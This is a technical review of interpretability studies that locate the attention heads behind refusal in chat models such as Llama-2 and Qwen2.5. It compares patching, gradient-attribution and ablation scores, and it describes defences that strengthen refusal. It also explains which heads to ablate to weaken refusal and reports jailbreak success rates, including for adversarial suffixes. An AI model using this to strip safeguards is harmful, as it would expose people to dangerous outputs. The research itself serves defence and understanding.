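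The random heads rule out general damage as the cause. But the test is partly circular, because the heads were also labeled by zeroing them, apparently on the same three prompt sets. Amplification is a more independent test. Multiplying the outputs of three safety heads by 5 lowered the rate from 16.0% to 4.4% on AdvBench and from 58% to 16% on MaliciousInstruct.

Safety heads may have different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether a request was harmful, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as answers. Zeroing the safety heads in Llama-2 reduced correct detection on AdvBench from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads seem to help the model recognise harm. Zeroing them in Qwen2.5 made no difference, but amplifying them by 5 cut detection from 97.1% to 44.6%. The team explains this by proposing that Qwen's heads drive refusal itself, so the amplified model refused even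 to answer the yes-or-no question. If so, two heads with equally high patching scores can contribute to different stages, one to recognising harm and the other to refusing.

### Using the two groups as a defence

Deng and colleagues turned the classification into a defence called Head Competition Steering. For every token of the reply, they run the model three times: once unchanged, once with the safety heads' outputs tripled and once with the continuation heads' outputs tripled. They then combine the logits as

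$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}}),$$

and pick the highest-scoring token. The strength $\alpha$ is 3 for Llama-2 and 2 for Qwen2.5. To avoid the cost of three runs per token, they also trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered one, using AdvBench prompts. The table gives attack success rates on the other two prompt sets and accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

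| | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unchanged | 26% | 58% | 31.6% |
| Llama-2, steered with random heads | 24% | 53% | 28.8% |
| Llama-2, steered | 11% | 10% | 29.8% |
| Llama-2, trained copy | 9% | 12% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5, unchanged | 36% | 68% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5, steered with random heads | 30% | 67% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, steered | 9% | 7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5, trained copy | 8% | 5% | 71.9% |

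The most important comparison here is with random heads. The same formula achieved very little with them, so the two-step selection had evidently found heads with some influence on refusal, regardless of the printed definition of the swap. Steering lowered Qwen2.5's IFEval score by about 11 points, and the trained copy recovered nearly all of that loss. The steered results are probably slightly inflated, since the team reports choosing $\alpha$ by its performance on these same two prompt sets, but that tuning can't explain a fall from 68% to 7%.

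## Estimating the effect of a swap from gradients

Exact activation patching needs a separate run for every head on every pair of prompts. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating the effects of all these swaps at once from a single gradient. Nguyen and colleagues used this method to shortlist heads.

The derivation starts by treating the refusal measure $M$, for example the logit difference, as a function of one head's output $h$, with everything else about the run held fixed. The head outputs $h_{\text{dst}}$ on the destination prompt and $h_{\text{src}}$ on the source prompt. Exact patching measures

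$$\Delta = M(h_{\text{src}}) - M(h_{\text{dst}}).$$

Over a short distance, a smooth function is nearly a straight line. A first-order Taylor expansion uses the line that touches $M$ at the destination run, which gives

$$\hat{\Delta} = (h_{\text{src}} - h_{\text{dst}}) \cdot \nabla_h M(h_{\text{dst}}).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h M$ holds one slope for each number in the head's output. Suppose the output has only two numbers, a swap changes them from (1, 2) to (3, 1), and the slopes are 0.5 and −0.2. The estimate is $2 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times (-0.2) = 1.2$. A real head outputs many numbers at every token position, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sums the products for all of them to get one score per head.

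### What one gradient buys

The estimate needs one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass from the refusal measure, which gives the gradients for all heads at once. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes. Exact patching needs 1,026 runs for Llama-2-7b-chat, which take about 250 times as much compute. The speed-up is larger if the experimenter wants a separate score at each token position. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times.

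Nanda found the gradient approximation decent for small activations such as head outputs but bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream, where a swap moves the model much further from the point at which the gradient was taken.

However, a linear estimate can't show how heads interact. The estimated effect of swapping several heads in the same layer is the sum of their individual estimates. If two heads form an OR gate, the gradient method will miss them, as replacing them one at a time does, and adding up their scores won't reveal them.

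The method also requires a refusal measure with a useful gradient. Attack success rate lacks one because it stays constant until an answer flips and then jumps. Researchers therefore have to use logits, probabilities or a KL divergence, usually for a single token.

### When the slope is flat

Suppose the probability of refusal is the logistic function of an internal quantity $u$, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and a swap moves $u$ from 6 to −2. The probability falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which is 0.0025 at $u = 6$. Multiplying this slope by the shift of −8 gives an estimated change of −0.02. In this failure, called saturation, a head that nearly decides the outcome appears irrelevant.

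The opposite swap, from −2 to 6, starts where the curve is steep, and its estimate of +0.84 is close to the true +0.88. Saturation alone could therefore produce a gap between the two directions, which makes such a gap weaker evidence of interacting components than it is with exact patching.

Using the logit difference removes the problem in this example. The log-odds of refusal are $u$ itself, so the slope is 1 everywhere and the estimate of −8 is exact. But the model contains other nonlinear functions, including the softmax in every later head, and changing the final measure doesn't make those linear.

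The initial slope can also overestimate the effect of a swap. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, gradually moved one connection in a small model from its original value to its swapped one and found that the measure rose at first and then levelled off.

### Averaging the slope along the way

Integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input words matter to a model, fixes saturation by averaging the slope over the whole path between the two outputs:

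$$\Delta = (h_{\text{src}} - h_{\text{dst}}) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_h M\big(h_{\text{dst}} + t\,(h_{\text{src}} - h_{\text{dst}})\big)\, dt.$$

This is exact, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. In practice, a computer calculates the slope at a few points. The table splits the shift from 6 to −2 into four steps of −2 and takes the slope at the midpoint of each step.

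| $u$ at the middle of the step | Slope of the refusal probability | Slope × −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.013 |
| 3 | 0.045 | −0.090 |
| 1 | 0.197 | −0.393 |
| −1 | 0.197 | −0.393 |
| Total | | −0.89 |

Four gradients bring the estimate from −0.02 to −0.89, almost exactly the true value. But each head has its own path, so an experimenter would need several gradients per head. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that ten steps per head takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Exact patching takes only one forward pass per head, so there is little reason to approximate it this way.

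Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found a cheaper path. They blend the two prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and run the model on each blend. One backward pass per blend then gives the gradient for every component. For a head, the score is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{IG}} = (h_{\text{src}} - h_{\text{dst}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_h M\Big(z_{\text{src}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(z_{\text{dst}} - z_{\text{src}})\Big),$$

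where $z$ stands for a prompt's embeddings. They found $m = 5$ sufficient. The saving has a price, since all the components now change together along the path. The average is therefore no longer guaranteed to equal the effect of swapping one head while the rest of the model starts from the destination run.

Hanna and colleagues call the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), where an edge is a connection between two components. Syed and colleagues had introduced the version without integrated gradients, which scores an edge by multiplying the change in one component's output by the gradient at the other component's input.

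To compare the two versions, Hanna and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring connections in GPT-2 small, replaced everything else with activations from the other prompt, and checked whether the model still did its task. Across six tasks, none of which involved refusal, EAP-IG did as well as the plain method or better. The differences were largest on subject-verb agreement and on naming the category a word belongs to. For subject-verb agreement, the plain method's selection failed completely until it contained 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections.

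### When two effects cancel

Also in March 2024, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues described in *AtP* a second way for the estimate to miss an important component. A head affects the logits both directly and through later components, and these two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a swap directly lowers the logit difference by 1.0 while later components raise it by 0.9, so the true effect is −0.1. If the gradient estimate is exact for the direct part but 10% too high for the indirect part, the total estimate is $-1.0 + 0.99 = -0.01$, a tenth of the true value.

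Self-repair produces this pattern, so gradient scores are probably least reliable for heads with strong backups. Nobody seems to have tested this for refusal.

The remedy, GradDrop, computes the estimate once for each layer while blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values and divides by one less than the number of layers, because blocking a head's own layer always gives zero. Suppose that, in the example, the model has 32 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.0, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 30 gives 0.01. The total is 1.3, and dividing by 31 gives 0.04. This is still well below 0.1, but it is four times the plain estimate and could move the head onto a shortlist.

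GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if it reuses some results, which still takes far less compute than patching 1,024 heads. The cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt pair, so Kramár and colleagues found less benefit from GradDrop when they averaged over many pairs. Because GradDrop takes absolute values, its scores also don't show whether a head promotes or suppresses refusal.

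Kramár and colleagues also corrected for saturation in attention. A head's queries and keys pass through a softmax, which is nearly flat when the head already puts almost all its attention on one token. They recompute the attention weights exactly after swapping a query or key, and use the gradient only after that point. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes. They call the combination of the two corrections AtP\*.

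The attention correction matters less for the head scores discussed here, because they usually come from swapping a head's output after it has computed its attention. Saturation in later heads can still distort the estimate, and AtP\* does not correct for that.

Kramár and colleagues use the estimate to choose which components to patch exactly, starting with the highest. Exact patching soon reveals any component that scored too high. One that scored too low is a bigger problem because it may never be patched. To check for such cases, they swap random subsets of the remaining components and compare the results with and without each component. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed. A refusal study that reports a gradient-based shortlist could run the same check to show how much confidence to place in its decision to leave out the other heads.

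### Later corrections

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same amount of compute as plain attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for passing a model's output backwards through its layers. The backward pass treats attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants, which removes two sources of curvature. The estimates improved greatly for MLP blocks and the residual stream but less for attention. Holding attention weights constant also means that the score leaves out any influence a head has by changing the attention weights of later heads.

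Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to curvature in the network after the patched component. Correcting only for the component's own curvature made the estimates worse. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = h_{\text{src}} - h_{\text{dst}},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the head's output. The size of the added term divided by the size of $\hat{\Delta}$ is their reliability score. A small value means that the first estimate is probably sound, and they recommend treating anything above 0.3 as suspect. On Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad.

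In the logistic example, the second-order term is −0.08, so the reliability score is about 4, which correctly flags the estimate as unreliable. The correction barely helps, because it only moves the estimate from −0.02 to −0.10. Splitting the shift into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.92. On a Pythia-410M task with large swaps, Zhang and Wang found that one correction more than doubled the error, while five steps brought it below the original error.

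The extra computation is harder to justify for heads. By Zhang and Wang's count, a correction takes two backward passes per head, while an exact swap takes one forward pass. With about a thousand heads, an experimenter might as well patch the ones whose estimates are doubtful.

Together with Zheng, they did this in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). A few components account for most of the error, and each component's error is consistent across prompts for the same task. They therefore measure a few components exactly and learn corrections for the rest from exact measurements on earlier prompts or on the prompt itself. If errors in refusal scores are equally consistent, exact swaps on a small sample of harmful prompts could correct the scores on a much larger set. But a correction learned on one kind of request might not work for another.

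### Why a KL measure can give zero for every head

KL divergence works for any task and doesn't require a choice of refusing and complying tokens. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) prefers it to task-specific measures because a search that maximises such a measure can select a part of the model that performs the task more strongly than the whole model does. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that researchers often judge the selected parts by KL divergence, so scoring with it optimises the quantity they will later report.

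It fails completely with a plain gradient estimate, however. Let $p$ be the intact model's distribution over next tokens and $q$ the distribution after a change, computed from logits $z$. The slope of the divergence with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = q_v - p_v.$$

Before any change, $q$ equals $p$, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Attribution patching multiplies each head's change by this gradient, so it gives every head a score of zero. Syed and colleagues pointed this out and avoided it by using measures such as the logit difference.

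EAP-IG also avoids this problem, because the model's output on a blended prompt already differs from its output on the original, so the slopes are no longer zero. In the logistic example, with refusing and complying as the only two outcomes, the true KL divergence after the swap is 2.10. The plain estimate is 0, and averaging the slopes over the same four points as before gives 2.09.

The sum that Hanna and colleagues use ends at the unmodified prompt, where the KL gradient is zero, so one of the five steps contributes nothing. The version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* starts at the other prompt and stops one step short, which would avoid this. Another solution is to measure the divergence from the source run's distribution, because that divergence is above zero before the swap and usually has a nonzero gradient there. Deng and colleagues' patching score has this form, so a gradient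 could approximate it.

### An application to editing weights

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used EAP-IG with a KL measure to decide which weights to edit. They wanted models to refuse harmful requests more often in five categories, such as crime and hate, without refusing harmless ones. Their method scores output channels of MLP blocks rather than heads, but the measurement would work the same way for heads.

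The method runs the model twice on each harmful prompt, once with a refusing opening added and once with a complying one. It measures the KL divergence from the refusing run's distribution at the last input token. It then averages each channel's absolute scores over prompts and keeps the top 15% or 20% of channels, which hold less than 5% of the model's parameters. Changing only those channels, it trains one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, then adds a multiple of the difference between the copies' weights to the original weights.

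The most informative control applies the same kind of edit to the MLP output weights without the selection. The table gives refusal rates on crime-related prompts and their harmless counterparts.

| Model | Prompts | Original | Edited without selection | Edited with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful | 42.2% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | 1.2% | 15.4% | 2.6% |
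| Gemma-3-4B | Harmful | 34.8% | 83.0% | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Harmless | 1.4% | 3.0% | 2.8% |

In Llama, the selection removed most of the unwanted refusals with little downside. The benefit is less clear for health requests, where five of six models refused fewer harmful prompts after the edit with selection than after the edit without it. Changing fewer weights may itself reduce side effects, so a comparison with random selections of the same size would be a stricter test of the scores.

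It is also doubtful that the scores locate the decision to refuse. They are measured at the last input token, which comes after the added opening, and that opening is already the start of a refusal or a compliant reply. A component could score highly because it helps continue an apology fluently, even if it plays no part in recognising that the request is harmful. Measuring at the end of the chat template, before any reply, would better separate these two roles.

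### Refusals that unfold over many tokens

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) object to measuring refusal by a single token. A refusal spans many tokens, so a measure such as the probability of "I" is only a proxy for it, and "I" can also begin a helpful answer. They found that attribution patching on its own often picked out irrelevant parts of the model, because the scores depended entirely on the difference between the two chosen tokens.

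They score features rather than heads. A feature is one direction in the large dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few of these directions. As a remedy, they first restrict the candidates to the ten features per layer that point most nearly along the refusal direction, then rank only those with attribution patching. Finally, they change the selected features throughout the reply and have a classifier judge up to 256 tokens.

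In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, this combination found features with a much stronger effect on refusal than attribution patching alone did. Choosing features by direction alone worked in Llama but not in Gemma, so the gradient step does help. The team selected and evaluated the features on the same prompts, which suits their aim of finding what caused those refusals but doesn't show that the selection generalises.

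The same approach should work for heads, using the projection onto the refusal direction to make the shortlist. But this projection can miss heads that detect harm early, so the shortlist could exclude them before the gradient step. The full replies are only a final check, and the ranking still depends on one token.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) instead extended the gradient estimate to the whole reply. They studied steering, in which an experimenter adds or subtracts a refusal vector in the residual stream. The two runs use the same text and differ only in whether steering is on. The integration path gradually increases the steering strength. At each position in a fixed reply, they measure the logit difference between the steered model's top token and the unsteered model's top token. They skip positions where the two tokens match and average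 the scores over the rest.

In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, about a tenth of the connections after the steering layer recovered 85% of the steering's effect on this measure. In Gemma and Llama, random sets twice that size recovered less than 10%. Keeping all attention weights at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by only 8.83%, so most of the effect came from changes in what the heads copied rather than in which tokens they attended to. If that also holds for ordinary refusals, relevance patching loses little accuracy by treating attention weights as constant.

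Averaging over the reply means that wording can again affect the score, because a position where the models' predictions differ between "help" and "assist" counts in the same way as one where they differ between "cannot" and "can". Steering is also an artificial intervention, and the components that carry an added refusal vector forward may not be the ones that detect a harmful request. Applying the same multi-token measure to matched harmful and harmless prompts would come closer to ordinary refusal, but the two prompts lead to different replies, so an experimenter would have to choose which reply to hold fixed.

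## How far the different scores agree

Two unrelated top-ten lists from Llama-2's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, and about 91% of such pairs would share none. The chance that they share two or more is about 1 in 270, so an overlap of two is good evidence that both scores reflect a common property. But that overlap is little help in deciding which heads to study or protect, because eight of the ten would still depend on the choice of score.

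Longer lists share more heads by chance, and two random lists of 100 share about ten. Chance overlap also grows when both scores favour the same layers. If both top tens come from the same five layers, which hold 160 heads, the average overlap rises to 0.6 heads, and unrelated rankings share two or more heads about one time in eight. A fair baseline therefore draws its random heads from the layers that the scores favour.

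Overlap figures from different papers aren't directly comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. Top-k overlap divides the number of shared heads by k. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026), an audit of four ways to locate safety-related parameters, uses intersection over union, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. Two lists of ten heads with five in common score 50% on the first measure and 33% on the second. Cheng and colleagues divide by the size of the smaller set, so a short list contained entirely in a longer one scores 100%.

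### Two ablations, two lists

Zhou and colleagues ranked Llama-2's heads with the dataset-level version of Ships, once using uniform-attention ablation and once using value scaling, and found minimal overlap between the two top-ten lists. The uniform-attention list weakened refusal greatly, while the value-scaling list hardly weakened it at all.

The value-scaling list may be mostly noise. If removing any single head's output barely changes the model's internal vectors, the top ten heads just have the largest of a thousand tiny scores, and their order depends on small chance differences. Consistent with this, the value-scaling list changed more between prompt sets than the uniform-attention list did.

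However, value scaling weakened Llama-2's refusals about as much as uniform attention did when Zhou and colleagues chose three heads separately for each prompt. The gap between the two methods is also smaller in Vicuna. The table gives the average increase in attack success rate after ablating one to five heads chosen for the whole dataset.

| Model | Prompt set | Uniform attention | Values scaled to near zero |
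|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | MaliciousInstruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
| Llama-2 | JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna | MaliciousInstruct | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Vicuna | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 |

On MaliciousInstruct, value scaling reduced Vicuna's refusals slightly more than uniform attention did, although the difference of 0.02 is only two prompts out of 100. The large gap in Llama-2 is therefore not a general property of the two ablations.

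In all these results, the list of heads and the method of removal change together. A crossed test would separate their effects by zeroing the heads from the uniform-attention list and applying uniform attention to the heads from the value-scaling list. If zeroing the first group leaves refusal intact, the averaged output caused the damage, not the loss of what those heads normally supply. If uniform attention on the second group stops refusal, the value-scaling list did contain influential heads, and self-repair had probably hidden their importance.

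Cheng and colleagues tested whether different refusal-steering vectors act through the same connections between components. They derived vectors in three ways and used gradients to find the connections that carried each vector's effect. The vectors were only modestly similar, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction), but the sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A set found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another, which is stronger evidence than overlap alone because it shows that the sets are largely interchangeable in use. The study used only one scoring method, though, so it doesn't show that different scoring methods would agree.

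Another result from the steering-vector experiment seems to contradict the Llama-2 findings. Almost none of the most important connections led into a head's queries or keys, which determine where it attends. They led mainly into the values that heads copy, the MLP blocks and the final conversion to logits. Yet uniform-attention ablation, which disrupts only where a head attends, was the more damaging method in Llama-2. Heads have different tasks in the two experiments. A steering vector supplies a ready-made refusal signal at every position, so later heads only have to copy it. With an ordinary harmful request, some head must first find the harmful word, which depends on its attention weights.

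### Gradient estimates and exact patching

Attribution patching estimates the quantity that activation patching measures, so if the two differ for a head, the attribution patching score is wrong.

The most detailed check on individual heads comes from a task unrelated to refusal. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads with recordings of human brain activity. The models had to continue patterns such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word is "risk". To score a head by exact patching, the team inserted its average output on intact patterns into a run on a scrambled pattern and measured the gain in the probability of the right answer. They also estimated these gains from gradients.

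In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, the two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.983, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. Their Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, was just 0.60. The two top-20 lists shared 19 heads (95%), whereas two random lists of 20 would share 0.08 on average. The overlap was 90% for the top 50 and 91% for the top 150.

These figures can all be true at once because a few heads have large effects and most have almost none. The table shows this with eight invented heads, numbered in order of exact score.

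| Head | Exact score | Gradient estimate | Rank by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 8 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation here is 0.99, because the three large scores dominate it and the estimates for them are close. The top-3 overlap is 100%. But the Spearman correlation is only 0.60, because it gives a swap between two negligible heads as much weight as a swap between two important ones. The top-k overlap is the most relevant of the three for choosing heads to study, while the Spearman correlation is more relevant for judging whether a mid-ranked head matters more than its neighbour. Pinier and colleagues warn that the complete rankings are not interchangeable, and that one model's result may not hold for others.

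They also tested whether a ranking based on swaps predicts the effect of zeroing. Removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, 2.4% of the total, cut accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the task from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. In 17 models, nearly all scored using gradient estimates, removing the top 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points more than removing the same number of random heads. At least for this task, scores from swapping and zeroing agree about which large groups of heads matter, but they might not agree about the top ten heads.

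No published work appears to compare gradient estimates with exact patching for individual attention heads in refusal. Nguyen and colleagues come closest, plotting the two against each other for MLP blocks in the five most influential layers of each model. For heads, they used the gradient to make a shortlist and report only the exact effects of the shortlisted heads.

They warn that the two methods can disagree even about sign, so a component that promotes refusal according to its gradient score may actually suppress it. They report sign flips for many components, and single out the models they had trained with written reasoning. They attribute the flips to the gradient capturing a component's direct effect but not its indirect effects through later components. This explanation seems doubtful, because the gradient runs back through every later layer and so includes indirect effects to a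 first approximation.

Curvature is a more likely cause. Suppose the refusal measure changes by $-t + 3t^2$ as an experimenter moves a component's output from its original value ($t = 0$) to the swapped one ($t = 1$). The gradient estimate is the slope at $t = 0$, which is −1, but the full swap changes the measure by +2. The estimate has the wrong sign because the curve turns upward soon after it starts.

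A wrong sign does the most harm at the shortlisting stage. If the shortlist ranks heads by signed score, a head with a strong effect but a wrongly signed estimate drops to the bottom and nobody patches it. Ranking by absolute size avoids this, though it still misses heads whose estimates are too close to zero. Without a head-level comparison, we can't tell how often either error occurs with refusal.

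Nguyen and colleagues also restricted their shortlist to heads in five layers, which affects comparisons with other scores. They first swapped the whole residual stream one layer at a time, then searched for heads only in the five layers where this had the largest effects. The effects peaked in late layers, where a swap carries over a decision that the model has nearly finished making. They defend this choice by arguing that early layers would reflect concepts of harm learned in pre-training, not the execution of refusal. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means that their heads are in late layers by design.

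### Four answers for one model

Researchers have applied four kinds of score to Llama-2-7b-chat, and each points to a different part of the model's 32 layers.

| Score | Layers | What it compares | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-attention ablation (Zhou and colleagues) | 2 | The same harmful prompt with and without the ablation | Harmful answers |
| Activation patching (the six-head experiment) | 5 to 10 | Harmful and harmless objects in the same sentence | "Sorry" minus "Sure", after a swap at one template token |
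| Projection (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*) | Mainly 12 and 16 | Nothing, since one run gives the score | Output along the refusal direction at the last token |
| Path patching (Deng and colleagues) | 15 to 17 and 25 to 27 | Refused and answered versions of the same harmful request | KL divergence of the next-token distribution |

Path patching and the projection score overlap most clearly at layer 16, which is weak evidence that they agree. Path patching highlights six of the 32 layers, so if the projection score's two main layers were picked at random, at least one would be among those six about a third of the time.

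Some disagreement would arise even if all four scores measured the same property, because the studies used different prompts. If two rankings correlate with repeats of themselves at $r_1$ and $r_2$ when researchers draw new prompts, the correlation between them is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

Two scores that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at only about 0.6 if $r_1 = r_2 = 0.6$. This kind of noise can reorder heads of similar importance, but it is less likely to move the top of a ranking from layer 2 to layer 27, so differences between the methods probably explain most of the spread.

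**Token position.** The six-head experiment tested heads at a single template token after the request. Attention in layers 5 to 10 supplied most of the refusal signal there, and the experiment then patched individual heads in those layers only. It could not have identified an important head in layer 2 or layer 16. Its result shows which heads bring the signal to that token and doesn't conflict with evidence that other heads matter elsewhere.

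The projection score similarly misses heads that act before the last token, whereas ablation with uniform attention changes a head's output throughout the prompt. A layer-2 head can therefore have a large effect under ablation and a projection near zero.

Swapping a head's output between two prompts can reveal the head only if its output differs between them. Suppose a head that detects harm writes 5 along some direction on any harmful prompt and 1 on a harmless one. Swapping between a harmful and a harmless prompt changes its output by 4. Deng and colleagues swapped between two versions of the same harmful request, where this head writes 5 both times, so its score would be zero. The heads they did find may still help to recognise harm, because a head can do that and also respond differently to the two versions. Their yes-or-no test suggested that these heads do help with recognition in Llama-2.

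**Direct and total effects.** Ablation and activation patching both include how later layers respond to a head's changed output. Projection leaves this out. Path patching also leaves out effects that run through later heads, if Deng and colleagues held all other components fixed as they describe. Early heads act mainly through later components, so scores based only on direct contributions should favour heads in late layers.

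The table fits this expectation, since the two total-effect scores point to layers 2 to 10 and the two direct-effect scores point to layers 12 to 27. But with only four rows, the two direct-effect scores would point to the later layers by chance one time in six. The studies also differ in several other ways, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

The residual stream grows as each layer adds to it, which is why Nguyen and colleagues divided their refusal directions by the stream's average length at each layer. The projection score for heads does not include this correction. If an early head writes 1 along the refusal direction when the stream has length 10, and a late head writes 3 when the stream has length 100, the late head scores three times as high, even though its output is 3% of the stream's length, compared with 10% for the early head.

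The absolute size is a better guide to how much a head adds directly to the final result, but the relative size is a better guide to its influence on the next layer, because each layer rescales the stream before using it. The higher projection scores in middle and upper layers may therefore partly reflect the growth of the stream.

The six heads act at a token that belongs to Llama-2's chat template. Zhou and colleagues mostly used a plain template without that token, so the same heads could not have played quite the same role in their runs. But the template can't explain the layer-2 result, because ablating the safety head also weakened refusal under the official template, though less strongly.

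### Early and late heads in one pathway

If early heads detect harm and later ones turn the signal into a refusal, scores that point to different layers could all be right. Chu and colleagues tested this idea in six models, including Llama-2. They found detection heads, whose attention moves to a harmful word, mainly in early and middle layers, and refusal heads in late ones.

They tested the link between the two groups by ablation as well as by swapping outputs. They zeroed the top 1%, 3% and 5% of heads on the detection list and measured how strongly the refusal heads still wrote along the refusal direction. This fell steadily in all six models, while zeroing the same number of random heads had little effect on average over ten draws. But the random heads came from the whole network, so part of the difference could be due to which layers the detection heads are in.

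Another of their experiments indirectly measures how different the two lists are. They doubled the outputs of the top 3% of heads on one list or both and counted safe responses to AdvBench prompts with an added suffix designed to defeat refusal. A head on both lists would presumably have its output doubled only once, so if the lists held the same heads, doubling both would have no more effect than doubling either one.

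| Model | Unchanged | Detection heads doubled | Refusal heads doubled | Both doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 55% | 68% | 75% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 97% | 92% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 79% | 65% | 86% |
| Guanaco-7B | 6% | 8% | 18% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 91% | 88% | 93% |

In Llama-2, doubling the detection heads added 13 percentage points and doubling the refusal heads added 20. Doubling both added 32, almost the sum, so the two scores must have picked substantially different heads, and both groups affected safety. In Qwen2.5, doubling both groups did little more than doubling the detection heads alone. The lists may overlap more there, or both groups may strengthen the same signal until strengthening it further has no effect. Llama-3 and Qwen3 were already close to 100% after one change, so overlap is hard to judge from them.

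Among the heads that Yan and colleagues selected in Qwen3-4B, the most influential were also concentrated in the lower layers. Those heads attend to the empty reasoning space rather than to a harmful word, so they may have a different function from the detection heads.

A staged pathway would explain much of the Llama-2 table. The layer-2 head could extract information about the request, heads in layers 5 to 10 could move it to the template, and later heads could write the refusal signal. Nobody has traced a connection between these heads, though, and the link between early and late heads appears weak in Llama-3. Removing the harmfulness signal from that model's detection heads barely changed its refusal heads, which seem to get most of their signal by another route.

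### Which differences are real disagreements

Scores can rank heads differently without contradicting each other. The six patched heads can induce refusal but aren't necessary for it, which is compatible with finding other heads whose disruption makes the model comply. A head can also write strongly along the refusal direction and still be replaceable. Calling all of these "safety heads" can make compatible results seem to conflict.

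Disagreement between two scores is a real conflict when both methods estimate the same quantity, as gradient estimates and exact patching do, or when the scores lead to opposite predictions about one intervention. The top ten from Deng and colleagues is an example of the second case, because anyone who took a high patching score to mean that a head supports refusal would have been wrong about the continuation heads.

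The layer 2 result is the hardest to interpret. If the head extracts harmful content, as Zhou and colleagues believe, replacing its output on a harmful prompt with its output on a matched harmless one, at every position, should also weaken refusal. If this swap has no effect but uniform attention still stops refusal, the head's average over all tokens is probably disrupting later layers, and the head may not carry information about harm at all. The six-head experiment doesn't settle this, because it never patched individual heads in layer 2 and mainly swapped in the opposite direction. The missing swap takes only a few forward passes per pair of prompts.

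## Whether the top-ranked heads hold across prompts and models

Even when heads are scored the same way, their ranking can change if the experimenter uses other prompts, retrains the model or switches to a different one. Unless a list of refusal heads holds across some of these changes, it describes the result of a single experiment and provides little evidence about the model.

### Changing the harmful prompts

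Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-2's top ten heads varied less between prompt sets with uniform attention than with value scaling. They also swept all 1,024 heads, and the few whose ablation noticeably raised the attack success rate were the same on JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. This supports the result for uniform attention and is a more direct check, because it uses the model's replies rather than the singular value decomposition behind the dataset-level score.

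Arditi and Obeso also found some stability in their early patching experiments on the same model, with four heads common to several prompt templates. For comparison, two random sets of six heads from the layers they searched (5 to 10) would share about 0.2 heads on average.

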